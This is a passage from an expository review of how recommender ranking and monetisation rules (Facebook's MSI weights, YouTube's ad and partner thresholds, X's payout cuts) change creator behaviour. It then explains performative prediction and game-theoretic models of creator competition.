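| Spring 2020 | Downstream MSI loses influence for civic and health posts |
| 2020 | All emoji reactions drop to one and a half likes |
| September 2020 | Anger drops to zero, "love" and "sad" rise to two likes, and one-character comments, until then worth 15 likes, stop counting |
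| January 2021 | The maximum multiplier for live video drops from 600 to 60 |
| August 2021 to July 2022 | Comments and shares lose weight for political posts, first in tests and then worldwide |
| April 2023 | User surveys gain weight for political posts |
| 2024 to 2025 | Users get a setting for political content; at first they have to change it to see more, later to see less |

The angry emoji may not have been the most important part of this story, though it became the best known. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the *Post*'s headline because the extra weight applied to all five new emoji. Figures in the leaked documents support the objection. In 2020 users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, angry reactions would have added about 2 billion points and love reactions 55 billion. Angry reactions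 could make a large difference only to posts that attracted far more of them than usual. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that misinformation and toxic political posts were among those that did.

Some corrections failed because of how posts were scored. When Facebook's systems judged a post to be harmful, they could halve its score. An average post scored a few hundred, but scores had no upper limit and a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

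Other changes met resistance because they might lower the metric. Early tests showed that weakening downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. When Anna Stepanov's team proposed doing this more widely in 2020, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to Stepanov's notes, would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company was using its proxy to judge a change meant to correct that proxy. When it removed the weight on anger a few months later, its own measures showed that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence and were just as active.

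The corrections from 2021 onward seem to have affected creators less than the original change. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares reactions to news posts with reactions to posts by businesses such as Walmart, Netflix and the NFL, which Facebook had no reason to demote. The comparison group makes this a better design than a projection from earlier years. Reactions to news fell, but Zaman and colleagues found that after early 2021 the number of political posts dropped by only about half a percent, and their share didn't measurably change. Pages that had stopped posting about other subjects had no new reason to start again.

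Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* quotes Facebook's public defense that a ranking change is not "the source of the world's divisions" and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades. This reasonably answers the charge that Facebook polarized whole countries, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that the new points gave publishers and parties a reason to post differently. The causal evidence for that claim is moderate at best. Several kinds of creators in several countries described the same incentive, and large datasets moved in the expected direction, but no one outside the company has compared creators who faced the new ranking with similar creators who didn't.

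### YouTube's ten-minute threshold

In 2012 YouTube began to favor videos that people watched for longer over videos that got more clicks. Ranking by views had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. The change applied across the site, so there is little to compare it with. Two later changes to YouTube's pay rules had much narrower effects, and researchers have learned more from them.

For years, YouTube let creators place only one ad break in a video shorter than ten minutes and as many as they liked in a longer one. (It lowered the threshold to eight minutes in 2020.) Few creators knew about this until November 2015, when a new editing tool made the option obvious. Kerkhof (2021), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, collected 1.3 million videos from 15,877 German channels whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes. The number of videos didn't jump at ten minutes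 before the new tool, but afterwards videos bunched just above that length, mainly on channels whose videos had already been close to the threshold. Channels with ads began to make more videos of ten to fourteen minutes, while channels without ads didn't.

Kerkhof tested whether the chance to show more ads also changed what videos were about. She called a video mainstream if at least one of its keywords was among the 1% that attracted the most views in its category that month. Creators who care most about money might both lengthen their videos and choose popular subjects, so comparing channels that moved to longer videos with those that didn't would be misleading. Instead, she used the typical length of a channel's videos before November 2015 as an instrument, a variable that affects who gets the treatment but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. A creator who usually made nine-minute videos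 could reach ten minutes more easily than one who made three-minute videos, and neither had chosen their usual length with the threshold in mind.

Each extra minute of typical length raised the chance that a channel moved to longer videos by about 2.9 percentage points. It also lowered the chance that the channel's later videos were mainstream by about 0.6 points. If the second change happened only because of the first, the effect on a channel that moved is

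−0.6 / 2.9 ≈ −0.2, or a fall of about 20 percentage points.

Around 45% of videos were mainstream to begin with, so the shift was large. It appeared only among channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, which had more to gain from extra ads.

Kerkhof's explanation is that viewers dislike ads, so a creator who covers the same subject as hundreds of others can't show more ads without losing viewers, while one with an unusual subject can. But Sun and Zhu (2013), whom Kerkhof cites, found that bloggers on a Chinese platform moved towards popular topics once they received a share of advertising revenue. The ads there weren't intrusive, so bloggers had no reason to avoid competition and went after the largest audience, much as the Kenyan writers did when they turned to politics.

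The channels that moved also uploaded about two more videos a month and only slightly fewer mainstream ones, so the mainstream share fell mostly because they added videos on other subjects. This gave viewers more variety, although the videos got fewer likes relative to their views.

The result depends heavily on the instrument, since a plain comparison of the two groups showed almost no difference. Kerkhof reports that the channels' earlier video lengths had no visible relationship with changes in their subjects before November 2015, which supports the design. But the design can't separate the effect of ads from the effect of length, because stretching a video to ten minutes changes the video as well as the room for ads, and some subjects may suit a longer format. Few creators used the extra breaks. In a random sample of 500 channels with ads, the share of videos over ten minutes with more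 than one break rose only from 17.7% to 20.7%. This casts some doubt on the idea of ads as a price, but matters less for the broader finding that a threshold unrelated to subject matter made content more varied.

### Small channels lose their pay

YouTube shares advertising revenue with creators through its partner program. In 2012 it opened the program to almost everyone, including people who posted offensive or low-quality videos. In 2017 advertisers began a boycott because their ads were appearing next to hate speech. That year YouTube began requiring creators to have 10,000 lifetime views to apply, which could mean as little as 83 hours of watch time because YouTube counts a view after 30 seconds. In February 2018 it raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of watch time in the past twelve months. Existing partners who fell short lost their pay, even if nothing was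 wrong with their videos.

*Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares German creators just below 1,000 subscribers with those just above. A channel with 950 subscribers probably differs little from one with 1,050, apart from losing access to the program, so the rule is the likely cause of any sudden difference in behavior at the threshold. The two groups had behaved alike before the change. In the six months after it, creators below the threshold uploaded 2.8 fewer videos a month than those above it, in a sample that averaged 3.2. The share of likes among all likes and dislikes was also 4.8 percentage points lower for creators below the threshold, though this result is only marginally significant.

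Creators who lost access also used 25 fewer different keywords a month, and Abou El-Komboz and colleagues conclude that they covered a narrower range of subjects. The drop in uploads alone may explain this, since the average creator in the sample used about 13 different keywords per video, and 2.8 fewer videos would mean around 36 fewer keywords. The researchers found no change in how often creators chose mainstream subjects.

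According to YouTube, 99% of the creators who lost access had earned less than $100 in the previous year. The drop in uploads was concentrated among creators who had been on the site longer, and Abou El-Komboz and colleagues suggest that many of them minded losing their partner status. If so, losing recognition can matter more to creators than losing the money.

The direction of this effect is more credible than its size. The main sample has only 484 creators, about four-fifths of them below the threshold. The researchers had to estimate watch time by assuming viewers watched half of each video. Around 46% of the creators first selected left YouTube before the second round of data collection in 2020. The analysis covers only those who stayed, although a statistical correction for this did not change the results. Even with these problems, the two YouTube studies offer the strongest causal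 evidence of the three cases. Their findings apply to narrow groups, creators who could easily reach ten minutes in one study and creators with around 1,000 subscribers in the other.

### X cuts pay for clickbait

X began sharing advertising revenue with creators in July 2023. At first it paid them for ads shown among the replies to their posts, so a post that started a long argument earned more than one that people read and agreed with. In late 2024 X switched to paying for engagement from its paying subscribers. That removed the direct payment for replies, but a popular post still earned money even if its creator had copied it.

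Copying posts takes much less work than writing them, and by April 2026 some accounts on X were reposting other people's material in bulk. In posts reproduced by Impress Watch, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that flooding the feed with "100 stolen reposts and clickbait everyday" had crowded out real creators and held back new ones. In response, X cut payouts to these accounts, which it calls aggregators, to 60% of their usual amount for that pay period and announced a further 20% deduction for the next. An aggregator that used to earn $1,000 would get $600, then $400 or $480, depending on whether the second deduction applies to the original or the reduced sum. According to Verdict, X also cut payments to accounts that put "BREAKING" on nearly every post.

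X left the posts up, and TechRepublic's *X Cuts Clickbait Payouts and Exposes a Creator Program Problem* (2026) describes this as part of a pattern in which the company punishes unwanted behavior by reducing earnings. EMARKETER's *X cuts aggregator payouts to curb spam and reward original creators* reports that Bier said X would never infringe on speech or reach but would not pay for "manipulation of the program or our users". An account that posts bait for political influence therefore loses little. An account that posts for money may also continue, since 40% of the old pay can still exceed the cost of copying. Mick found that X's ranking code now also labels some kinds of bait, so posting those kinds may reduce a creator's reach too.

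This is the weakest of the three cases as causal evidence. Bier's account of why aggregators multiplied is plausible, and X has data on who earns what. But X has not released counts of reposts from before and after each formula, or a comparison with accounts outside the program. Account owners who wanted followers had reasons to copy popular posts before X paid anyone. X also made the deductions alongside other changes, so a later fall in clickbait would not show which change caused it.

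An account can easily avoid a penalty on a particular word, for example by replacing "BREAKING" with "JUST IN". In the same pay period, X also tested tools that identify who first posted a piece of content, and gave part of the revenue to that person. If the tools work, a copied post earns money for its original creator, and an aggregator can't avoid this by rewording its headlines.

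## Does retraining on creators' responses settle down?

Employees at Facebook, YouTube and X chose when to change their rules, but retraining is routine. Each new model learns partly from behavior that the previous one caused. The models could keep changing indefinitely, or they could settle on one that retraining no longer changes.

Economists worried about a similar loop long before recommenders existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that nobody can forecast an economy accurately, because people act on a published forecast and so change the outcome. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose that publishing a forecast *p* between 0 and 1 leads to an outcome *R*(*p*) in the same range. If *R* is continuous,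 its graph must meet the diagonal line where the outcome equals the forecast, and at that point the forecast is correct even though people reacted to it. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the idea to machine learning as performative prediction, and asked whether ordinary retraining finds such a point.

### The distribution map

Let *θ* be the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and let *z* be one piece of data, such as a video together with the engagement it received. The loss, ℓ(*z*; *θ*), measures how badly the model does on *z*, and Risk(*θ*, *Q*) is the average loss over a distribution of data, *Q*. In performative prediction, unlike in ordinary machine learning, the data distribution depends on which model the platform deploys. The distribution map *D* gives the distribution *D*(*θ*) that results from deploying model *θ*.

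The map covers every kind of response. If a new model leads creators to write more alarming titles, the mix of videos changes, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls covariate shift. If viewers then tire of such titles, the same video gets a different reaction, which the paper calls concept shift. The map contains only the resulting data, not the reasons people behaved as they did.

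A platform cares about the loss on the data it will actually get, which is the performative risk:

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*))

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A platform can check for stability by retraining and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check, because the platform would need to know what data every other model would produce.

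Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues measure this by the sensitivity *ε*, which bounds how far the data move when the model changes:

*W*(*D*(*θ*), *D*(*θ*′)) ≤ *ε* ‖*θ* − *θ*′‖

Here *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. If *ε* = 0, creators and viewers don't respond to the model, and the problem is ordinary machine learning.

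### A weight on one format

In an invented example, a platform uses its data to set a weight *θ* on one format, such as repair videos. Let *z* be the engagement that a video in this format attracts, and let the loss be *θ*²/2 − *θz*. The platform gains *θz* from promoting the format and loses *θ*²/2 because other videos get less room, so a negative loss is a net gain. For any fixed set of data, the weight that minimizes the average loss is the average of *z*.

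Without any promotion, the format attracts an average of 1. With promotion, creators put more effort into it. Say that a creator earns *θ* for each extra unit of engagement, and that adding *a* units costs 2*a*². The creator then does best by adding *θ*/4, so the average of *z* becomes 1 + 0.25*θ*, and *ε* is 0.25. If adapting were cheaper, at about 0.42*a*², the average would be 1 + 1.2*θ*. Each retraining sets the weight to the average that the previous weight produced:

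new *θ* = 1 + *ε* × old *θ*

| Retraining | Weight if *ε* = 0.25 | Weight if *ε* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.3125 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.328 | 5.37 |
| In the long run | 4/3 | grows without limit |

When creators respond weakly, the weight settles at 4/3. When they respond strongly, every increase in the weight causes an even larger increase at the next retraining. Retraining would leave a weight of −5 unchanged in this case, but it moves any other starting weight further from −5. In practice creators would run out of ways to raise engagement, or the platform would cap the weight.

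If viewers tire of whatever the platform promotes, the average falls as *θ* rises. With an average of 1 − 0.5*θ*, retraining gives 1, then 0.5, then 0.75, and the values approach 2/3, alternating above and below it.

### The retraining theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Both constants describe the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as *θ* changes. The loss is *γ*-strongly convex if the slope changes by at least *γ* for each unit that *θ* moves. It is *β*-smooth in the data if moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most *β*. In the example, the slope is *θ* − *z*, so both constants are 1 and retraining converges if *ε* is below 1.

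The proof compares two models a distance *d* apart. The data they produce differ by at most *εd*, so the slope of the loss differs by at most *βεd* between the two sets of data. If the platform now retrains on each set, the slope at one new model, measured on the other model's data, is at most *βεd*. Since slopes grow by at least *γ* per unit, the two new models are at most *βεd*/*γ* apart. If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, retraining has brought them closer together. A map that always shrinks distances by such a factor has exactly one fixed point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem, and repeating the map leads there from any start. After *k* rounds,

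‖*θ*ₖ − *θ*ₛ‖ ≤ (*εβ*/*γ*)ᵏ ‖*θ*₀ − *θ*ₛ‖

where *θ*ₛ is the stable model. With *ε* = 0.25, the distance to 4/3 falls to a quarter in each round, from 1.33 to 0.33 to 0.083.

A platform can also update its model in small steps instead of retraining from scratch. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later proofs that these updates converge under the same condition, even if each uses a single new data point. Deploying the model after every update works well when people respond weakly to it, but when they respond more strongly, the updates converge faster if the platform collects more data between deployments.

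### Cycles and jumps

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle down if any one of the three conditions isn't met. A strong response can keep it from settling, as in the case of *ε* = 1.2. If either of the other two conditions isn't met, retraining can fail to settle even when the response is tiny.

Suppose the platform drops the *θ*²/2 term, so the loss has no curvature, and keeps the weight between −1 and 1. Suppose also that viewers turn very slightly against whatever it promotes, so that the average of *z* is −0.01*θ*. A weight of 1 makes the format slightly unpopular, so retraining sets the weight to −1. That makes the format slightly popular, so retraining sets it back to 1. The weight jumps between the extremes forever, because without curvature a tiny change in the data can move the best model all the way across the range.

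The remaining condition, smoothness in the data, fails if a small change in behavior flips how the platform scores it. For example, a platform might count a view only after 30 seconds and set the weight to the share of views that count. Suppose every viewer watches for 30.1 seconds when the weight is 0 and 29.9 seconds when it is 1. At 0, all views count, so the platform sets the weight to 1. Then no views count, so it sets the weight back to 0. Real viewing times vary a lot, so the share of views that count would change more gradually with the weight, which would probably end the cycle.

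Neural networks don't satisfy the curvature condition because their loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by assuming that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than directly on its parameters. Two networks that make the same predictions then produce the same data, and the loss needs to be convex only in the predictions, as squared error is. This assumption is also more realistic, since creators can respond to how their posts rank but not to the model's parameters, which they can't see.

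### Learning and steering

In the example with *ε* = 0.25, the performative risk is *θ*²/2 − *θ*(1 + 0.25*θ*), which simplifies to *θ*²/4 − *θ*. It is lowest at a weight of 2, well above the 4/3 where retraining settles.

| | Weight 4/3 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the data that weight 4/3 produces | −0.89 | −0.67 |
| Loss after creators respond (performative risk) | −0.89 | −1.00 |
| Average engagement after creators respond | 1.33 | 1.50 |

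A platform that has settled at 4/3 and tests a weight of 2 on its logs would conclude that the change is a mistake, because the loss rises from −0.89 to −0.67. But if it makes the change anyway, creators make the format more engaging, which lowers the loss by another 0.33 and leaves the platform better off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects by writing *φ* for the model already in place:

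PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

A platform can lower Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) by fitting the existing data better, which is called learning. It can also lower the part in brackets by getting people to change their behavior in a way that suits its objective, which is called steering. Retraining involves only learning. Creators respond to each new model, but the training step doesn't take their next response into account, so the weight stops at 4/3.

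Steering isn't always worthwhile, even when creators respond. Suppose the platform used the squared error (*θ* − *z*)²/2 as its loss. This differs from the original loss only by *z*²/2, which doesn't contain *θ*, so the best weight for fixed data is the same, and retraining would go through the same sequence and settle at 4/3. But 4/3 would now also be optimal, as long as the spread of *z* stays the same, because a weight of 2 overstates the format's average engagement of 1.5 and so increases the error. Under the original loss, the platform accepts this mismatch because it gains from higher engagement. An engineer who sees only one dataset at a time would have no reason to prefer one loss to the other.

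The gap between the stable and the optimal weight can also be much larger. If *ε* is 0.6, retraining settles at 2.5, but the performative risk keeps falling as the weight rises, so the best weight is the maximum the platform allows. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the gap is at most 2*Lε*/*γ*, where *L* bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. With *ε* = 0.25 and weights limited to between 0 and 2, this bound is 1 and the actual gap is 2/3. With *ε* = 0.6 and a maximum weight of 10, the bound is 12, which is larger than any possible gap.

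To find the optimum, a platform has to learn how people respond to its models. It could deploy slightly different models and compare the results, or fit a mathematical model of the response and optimize against that. The fitted model will be wrong to some degree, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that using it can still get closer to the optimum than searching without one when data are scarce. How much a platform can gain by steering people also depends on how much it can change their behavior, which researchers call its performative power.

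### Stable and wrong

The definitions of stability and optimality don't include true value. Creators in the example could raise engagement by filming more carefully, as Tom did when he added the missing step to his video, or by using titles like "You are ruining your bike and don't know it". If engagement rises by the same amount either way, the loss and the distribution map are the same, and so are the stable weight of 4/3 and the optimum of 2.

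If all the extra engagement is gaming, the format is still worth only 1 to viewers. The stable weight then overrates it by a third, and the optimal weight by a factor of two. Gaming adds 0.33 to average engagement at the stable weight and 0.5 at the optimum. Moving from the stable to the optimal weight would therefore make the platform's feed worse while improving its measure of performance.

Settling can also hide the problem, because new data fit a stable model. While the weight is still changing, each new batch of data doesn't fit the model, so engineers can see that something is changing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

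Researchers disagree about whether a platform should limit its influence on the data or make use of it. Fybish and Susnjak describe both positions and an objection to each, drawn from the philosopher Khosrowi. Correcting for the influence may remove good effects, while welcoming it may let the developer's values shape predictions that are supposed to be credible. For recommenders, this choice matters less than it seems if engagement is the only target, because engagement remains a poor proxy however much the platform steers toward it.

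### Retraining when the response is strong

Many platforms probably influence their data strongly, since people mostly watch what the recommender shows them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can settle even then, if the platform adds a penalty on large predictions. Engineers commonly use such penalties, known as regularization, to stop a model from fitting noise.

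Hardt assumes that average engagement with item *x* is *s*(*x*) + *b* × *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction and *b* is the strength of the feedback. The remaining part, *s*(*x*), doesn't depend on the model, and Hardt calls it the stable signal. In one of Hardt's examples, the platform predicts watch time, shows videos with high predictions more prominently, and so increases their actual watch time. The stable signal might then be the quality of the video. With a penalty of size *δ*, retraining under squared error gives

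new *f*(*x*) = (*s*(*x*) + *b* × old *f*(*x*)) / (1 + *δ*)

and converges if *b* lies between −(1 + *δ*) and 1 + *δ*. In the example with *ε* = 1.2, a penalty of 0.5 changes the sequence of weights from 1, 2.2, 3.64 to 0.67, 1.2, 1.63, and it eventually settles at 3.33. The penalty works by adding curvature. It raises *γ* from 1 to 1.5, which is above 1.2.

Where the weight settles depends on the penalty. A penalty of 2.4 would bring it down to 0.45. If the feedback is equally strong for every item, the lower weight hardly affects a ranking, because all predictions shrink by the same factor and the items stay in the order of their stable signals.

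If some items depend on promotion more than others, their order can change. Suppose a careful video has a stable signal of 1.5 and gains nothing from promotion, while a weaker video has a stable signal of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.5. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 1.5 for the careful video and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 for the weaker one, so the weaker one ranks first. With a penalty of 1, the values are 0.75 and 0.67, so the careful video ranks first again. A large penalty can therefore reduce some of the advantage that comes from promotion.

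Retraining can't correct for clickbait. The stable signal is the engagement an item would attract regardless of what the model predicts for it, and an alarming title attracts clicks wherever it appears in the feed. Retraining would converge to an accurate measure of that attraction. Hardt's result is encouraging about self-fulfilling predictions but much less relevant to gaming.

Hardt also shows how to use two retrainings to measure the strength of the feedback. Without a penalty, the strength is the second change in the predictions divided by the first. In the example, the weight goes from 0 to 1 to 1.25, so the strength is 0.25/1 = 0.25, and the platform can calculate the stable weight of 4/3 without waiting for retraining to settle. This method fails if interest in the format changes for other reasons between retrainings, as it might during an election.

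No one seems to have published such measurements for a platform. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) say they know of no real-world dataset that records a full distribution map. Most experiments in the field use an ordinary dataset and simulate how people respond, often by assuming that they change their features to get a better score. It is therefore still unknown whether real recommenders fall below the threshold for convergence.

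### Memory and rival platforms

The basic theory assumes that creators respond fully to each model before the next retraining, and that the data depend only on the current model. Facebook's experience suggests otherwise, since the political share of pages' posts didn't measurably fall when the company partly reversed its 2018 change.

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension, developed by Brown and colleagues (2022), in which the next distribution depends on the current one as well as on the model. In a simple version, a fixed share of the data stays the same each round while the rest responds. If that share is four-fifths and *ε* is 0.25, retraining gives weights of 1, 1.05 and 1.09. The weight still settles at 4/3, but it takes about 15 further rounds to close nine-tenths of the remaining gap, compared with two when all the data responds. With *ε* = 1.2, the weights are 1, 1.24 and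 1.49. They still grow without limit, but slowly enough that a team might mistake the growth for an ordinary trend in taste.

These results assume that if a platform kept one model in place for long enough, the data would end up the same whatever they looked like at the start. This assumption fails when creators quit for good. Fybish and Susnjak describe a sampling feedback loop, in which a group supplies less data in each round and can eventually disappear from the training data. If Ana and others like her stop posting, later models have no data to learn how well careful videos do. De Pasquale and colleagues warn that a single correction to a ranking may not last, because the loop that caused the imbalance is still running.

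The basic theory also has only one learner, but many creators post the same video on several platforms. Suppose two platforms each retrain a weight on the same format, and creators respond to both, so that average engagement on each is 1 + 0.6 × (the sum of the two weights). On its own, each platform would settle, since 0.6 is below 1. Together, each platform's weight goes through 1, 2.2 and 3.64, the same runaway sequence as a single platform with *ε* = 1.2. Each platform's engineers could test their own feedback correctly and still not predict this. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that researchers have found some conditions under which several learners converge and others under which their models move chaotically, never settling or repeating.

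### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

Creators don't always respond smoothly. German YouTubers bunched their videos just above ten minutes because extra ad breaks started there. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction differs from models of strategic behavior mainly in assuming a smooth response instead of starting from what people want. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report two problems with starting from what people want. Assuming that everyone responds perfectly rationally to a cutoff produces jumps in behavior that people rarely show, and if only some people are strategic, a stable model may not exist. Adding some randomness to how people respond makes the results less fragile.

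In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves, without assuming smoothness, that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently when predictions affect an item's outcome but not its features. This holds however abruptly outcomes respond. Accurate here means multicalibrated, so that among items given a 30% chance of success, about 30% succeed, both overall and within each of many groups of items. The average error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations, which is as fast as in ordinary forecasting.

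The method keeps a running total of past errors, weighting errors from similar items and similar forecasts more heavily. For each new item, it looks for a forecast at which this total is zero, so that the next outcome can't add much to an existing bias in either direction. The final predictor picks one of the past forecasting rules at random each time, and this randomness lets it handle jumps.

Accurate forecasts of this kind can still be nearly useless. In Perdomo's example, an event happens with probability *p* + 0.01 if the forecast *p* is at most 0.5, and with probability *p* − 0.01 if it is higher. Every single forecast is therefore off by 0.01, but a forecaster who alternates at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average. This model is stable and passes the tests for accuracy. But its forecasts carry no information, since the event is a coin toss, and its average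 squared error is about 0.25, the worst of any model. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01, because it would make the outcome nearly certain.

Suppose a platform forecasts whether each video will become popular and promotes videos according to the forecast. If it forecasts 0 for every video, almost none become popular, and if it forecasts 1, almost all do. Both forecasts achieve the same minimum error, though viewers would surely care which one they got. Perdomo's recommendation to steer toward better outcomes therefore depends on having a loss that defines which outcomes are better.

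The result applies to viewers who watch a video because the recommender promoted it, but not to a creator who rewrites a title, because the title is a feature of the video. It also requires each outcome to depend only on the forecast for that item, but in a feed, a video's audience depends on the scores of the videos around it too.

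## What variety and volume of content does competition produce?

Performative prediction uses a single distribution map to describe how everyone responds to a model, but creators also respond to each other. A video on a minor subject may find a large audience if it is the only one on that subject, but hardly any audience if there are fifty. Researchers use game theory to predict what creators will make. They usually look for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no creator gains by changing only their own.

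Suppose 70% of users want topic A, 30% want topic B, and nobody watches anything off their topic. If two creators both choose A, each gets 35% of users. Switching to B would get either of them only 30%, so both stay and the B users get nothing. Better recommendations wouldn't help, because there is no B video to recommend. A third creator would choose B, which would get them 30% of users instead of 23.3% in A.

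As more creators join, they spread out roughly in proportion to demand. With ten creators, seven choose A, three choose B, and each gets 10%. Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024), in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems*, prove a general version for users who each want a single topic. No creator gains by moving from A to B if

*n*_A / *m*_A ≤ (*n*_B + 1) / *m*_B

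where *n* is the number of creators on a topic and *m* the number of users who want it. An equilibrium requires this for every pair of topics, in both directions. Small topics suffer most when creators are few. With two creators and two topics, the smaller topic needs more than a third of users before anyone serves it.

Differences in skill can also spread creators across topics. *PPA-Game* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models creators on the same topic as dividing its audience in proportion to how good they are at it. If 70% of users want topic A, 30% want topic B, and Ana is twice as good as Tom at A, then with both on A she would get 46.7% of users and he would get 23.3%. Tom does better by choosing B, where he gets the full 30%, so two creators are enough to serve everyone.

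### Exploration and broad appeal

Real videos can mix topics. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, allow for this with what they call an exposure game. Each creator picks the embedding of one item, meaning its list of numbers *s* in the recommender, and wants as many views as possible. All items have the same overall length, so nobody can win just by making every number larger. A user with list *c* sees item *i* with probability

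exp(*c* · *s*ᵢ / *τ*) / Σₖ exp(*c* · *s*ₖ / *τ*)

The temperature *τ* sets how closely the feed follows the scores. When *τ* is near zero, the item with the highest score gets every view. At higher temperatures, items with lower scores get views too, for example because the platform explores, showing some items partly to learn how people react.

In an invented example, half of users care only about repair and the other half care only about comedy. A pure repair video scores 1 with the first half and 0 with the second, while an equal blend scores 0.71 with both. Nine of ten creators make the blend, and the tenth is deciding what to make.

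| Temperature | Tenth creator's share of views with the blend | With a pure repair video |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.1% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the pure repair video gets two thirds of repair fans' views, which easily makes up for losing the comedy fans. At a temperature of 1, it gets only 13% of repair fans' views, because the feed gives little weight to its better fit.

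At very high temperatures, a creator's exposure rises almost in proportion to *s* · (the average of *c*), so every creator does best by aiming at the average user. Hron and colleagues prove that no creator can then gain more than a tiny amount by doing anything else. In this model, exploration hurts niche content because niche creators can no longer count on reaching their own audience, although people usually expect exploration to help by bringing such content more views. But the incentive to aim at the average user also gets weaker as the temperature rises. At a temperature of 1, the repair specialist in the example loses less than a tenth of their views, which someone who loves bicycles might accept.

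Acharya and colleagues also find that higher temperatures make content more alike, though their creators all pick the single most popular feature instead of a blend. The results differ because a creator who divides their effort equally scores 0.71 with each audience in the first model and 0.5 in the second. The more realistic figure probably varies by subject, and neither paper measures it.

### Genre and quality

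Creators also decide how much work to put in. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) models each item as a vector whose direction is its genre and whose length is its quality. An item of quality *q* costs *q*^*β* to make, so doubling quality multiplies the cost by 4 if *β* is 2 and by 16 if *β* is 4. The recommender shows each user the item that scores highest for them, and a creator's profit is the number of users they win minus the cost of making the item.

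Consider the repair and comedy fans again. A repair video that scores 1 with its audience costs 1, as does a comedy video, so the pair costs 2. A blend that scores 1 with both audiences needs a quality of √2 and costs 2^(*β*/2). If *β* is below 2, the blend is cheaper and everyone makes it. If *β* is above 2, the two separate videos are cheaper and creators specialize. For two equally large groups of users whose lists point in directions an angle *θ* apart, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that specialization begins at

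*β** = 2 / (1 − cos *θ*)

This gives 2 for an angle of 90°, 4 for 60° and about 15 for 30°. When tastes are similar, creators specialize only if costs rise very steeply with quality.

Another condition covers any number of users. Each item that costs at most 1 has a list of all users' scores for it, each raised to the power *β*. An equilibrium with a single genre exists if and only if no average of several such lists has a larger product of entries than the best single list. With *β* = 4, the best blend of repair and comedy gives each group 1/4, for a product of 1/16. Averaging the two specialized lists, (1, 0) and (0, 1), gives each group 1/2, for a product of 1/4, so creators specialize.

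This condition doesn't depend on the number of creators, although adding a third creator changed the outcome in the two-topic example. Creators in that example couldn't choose the quality of their content, but here they can. Winning a group that nobody serves well takes little effort, so some creator always has a reason to try.

Specialization can also let creators make a profit. If they all make the same genre, they compete on quality until their expected profit is zero, but if they specialize, they face less direct competition and can keep some of what they earn. With one repair fan, one comedy fan, two creators and *β* of at least 2, there is an equilibrium in which each creator wins one user on average, spends 2/*β* and keeps 1 − 2/*β*. At *β* = 4, each keeps half of their revenue. Users get videos closer to their taste, but creators are under less pressure to make them good, and Jagadeesan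 and colleagues leave open whether users gain overall. Each creator's profit shrinks toward zero as the number of creators grows, because the number of users limits their total revenue.

A platform can influence whether creators specialize through the way it designs its recommender. Using film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, Jagadeesan and colleagues estimated that the threshold for specialization generally falls as the lists of numbers representing users' tastes get longer, since longer lists distinguish tastes more finely.

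### A limit on what users lose

With two topics and two creators, users get 70% of the value they could have had. In a worse case, one topic has ten times as many users as each of nine others, and ten creators all choose the big one. Each creator earns as much as they would alone on a small topic, so nobody gains by moving. Users get 10/19, or 53%, of the value they could have had.

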